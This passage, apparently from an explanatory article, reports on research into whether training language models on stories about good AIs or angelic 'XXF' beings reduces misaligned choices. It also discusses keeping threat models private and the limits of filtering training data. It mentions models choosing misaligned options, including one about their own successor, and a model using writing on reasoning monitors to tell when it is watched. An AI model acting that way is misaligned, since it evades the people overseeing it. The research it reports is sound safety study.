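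Silverbook then produced 40,000 shorter stories to test another of Turner's suggestions. The stories introduce a new kind of being, the XXF, which has no bad reputation to overcome, so they don't have to outweigh all the bad AIs in fiction. XXFs are angelic helpers who appear in ancient Egypt, Song Dynasty China and the Great Depression, and are always good to people. After training a model on the stories, researchers could tell it that it was an XXF.

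Tice and colleagues tested both collections, using all the novels and about 29,000 of the stories. Neither reduced misalignment nearly as much as their own documents about AIs making the right choice in dangerous situations. A model told that it was one of the angelic beings chose the misaligned option less often than a model trained on ordinary text. However, they had also filtered out most other text about AI, which lowers the rate on its own, so the stories may not account for the whole difference.

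They suggest several reasons for the poor results. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, while their documents were only about the AI's decision. Their documents also closely resembled the test questions, which gave the documents an advantage. And a model this small may not be able to apply a lesson from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a decision about its own successor.

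Anthropic's stories worked better than the novels with far less text, about 30 million tokens against nearly 900 million. Its models were more capable, its stories described how the AI reached its decisions as well as what it did, and it combined them with documents that stated Claude's principles directly. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure why the stories worked. They believe it mattered that many showed an AI with good mental health, able to set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations, but they say any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough. The novels' poor results in Tice and colleagues' tests suggest that kindness alone isn't enough, at least for small models.

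In his second report, *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook wrote that he had become more pessimistic about using fiction to give an AI a character. Simple, repetitive statements that the angels are always good, and that the model is one of them, seemed to work better. He guessed that his stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model well. He also worried that telling a working system it is an angel would confuse it.

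Few people work on any of this. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* puts the number at between one and ten full-time researchers. (A hyperstition is an idea that makes itself true by spreading.)

### Whether to stop writing the warnings

If warnings about AI end up in its training data, writers might consider keeping them private. The post *Consider keeping your threat models private*, which responds to Hu and colleagues' results, recommends this only for threats that are very new, hard to think of or especially catastrophic. One commenter on Turner's post doubted that self-censorship could make any difference among trillions of tokens. The comments also include a worry that people will use the hypothesis as "a sort of cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warns about AI.

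Withholding stories about dangerous AI would certainly keep some people from seeing warnings they could act on, while the benefit is uncertain and probably tiny for any one story. It is also unnecessary if companies filter their training data, since they can exclude a story that people still read. Website owners can mark their sites as off-limits to the programs that collect training text, though some programs collect it anyway.

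Filtering has limits too. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, who studies how models generalise from their training, described a model trained on harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as a favourite composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify itself as him. A filter for material about evil AI would not have caught those facts, and even a careful human check would probably have missed them.

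In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding good examples did much more than filtering, and doing both was only slightly better than adding the examples alone (7% against 9% after post-training). They still see a use for filtering some technical writing, such as detailed discussions of how researchers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model might use those discussions to work out when it is being watched. By that standard, a company has more reason to remove some LessWrong research posts than to remove *Friendship is Optimal*.
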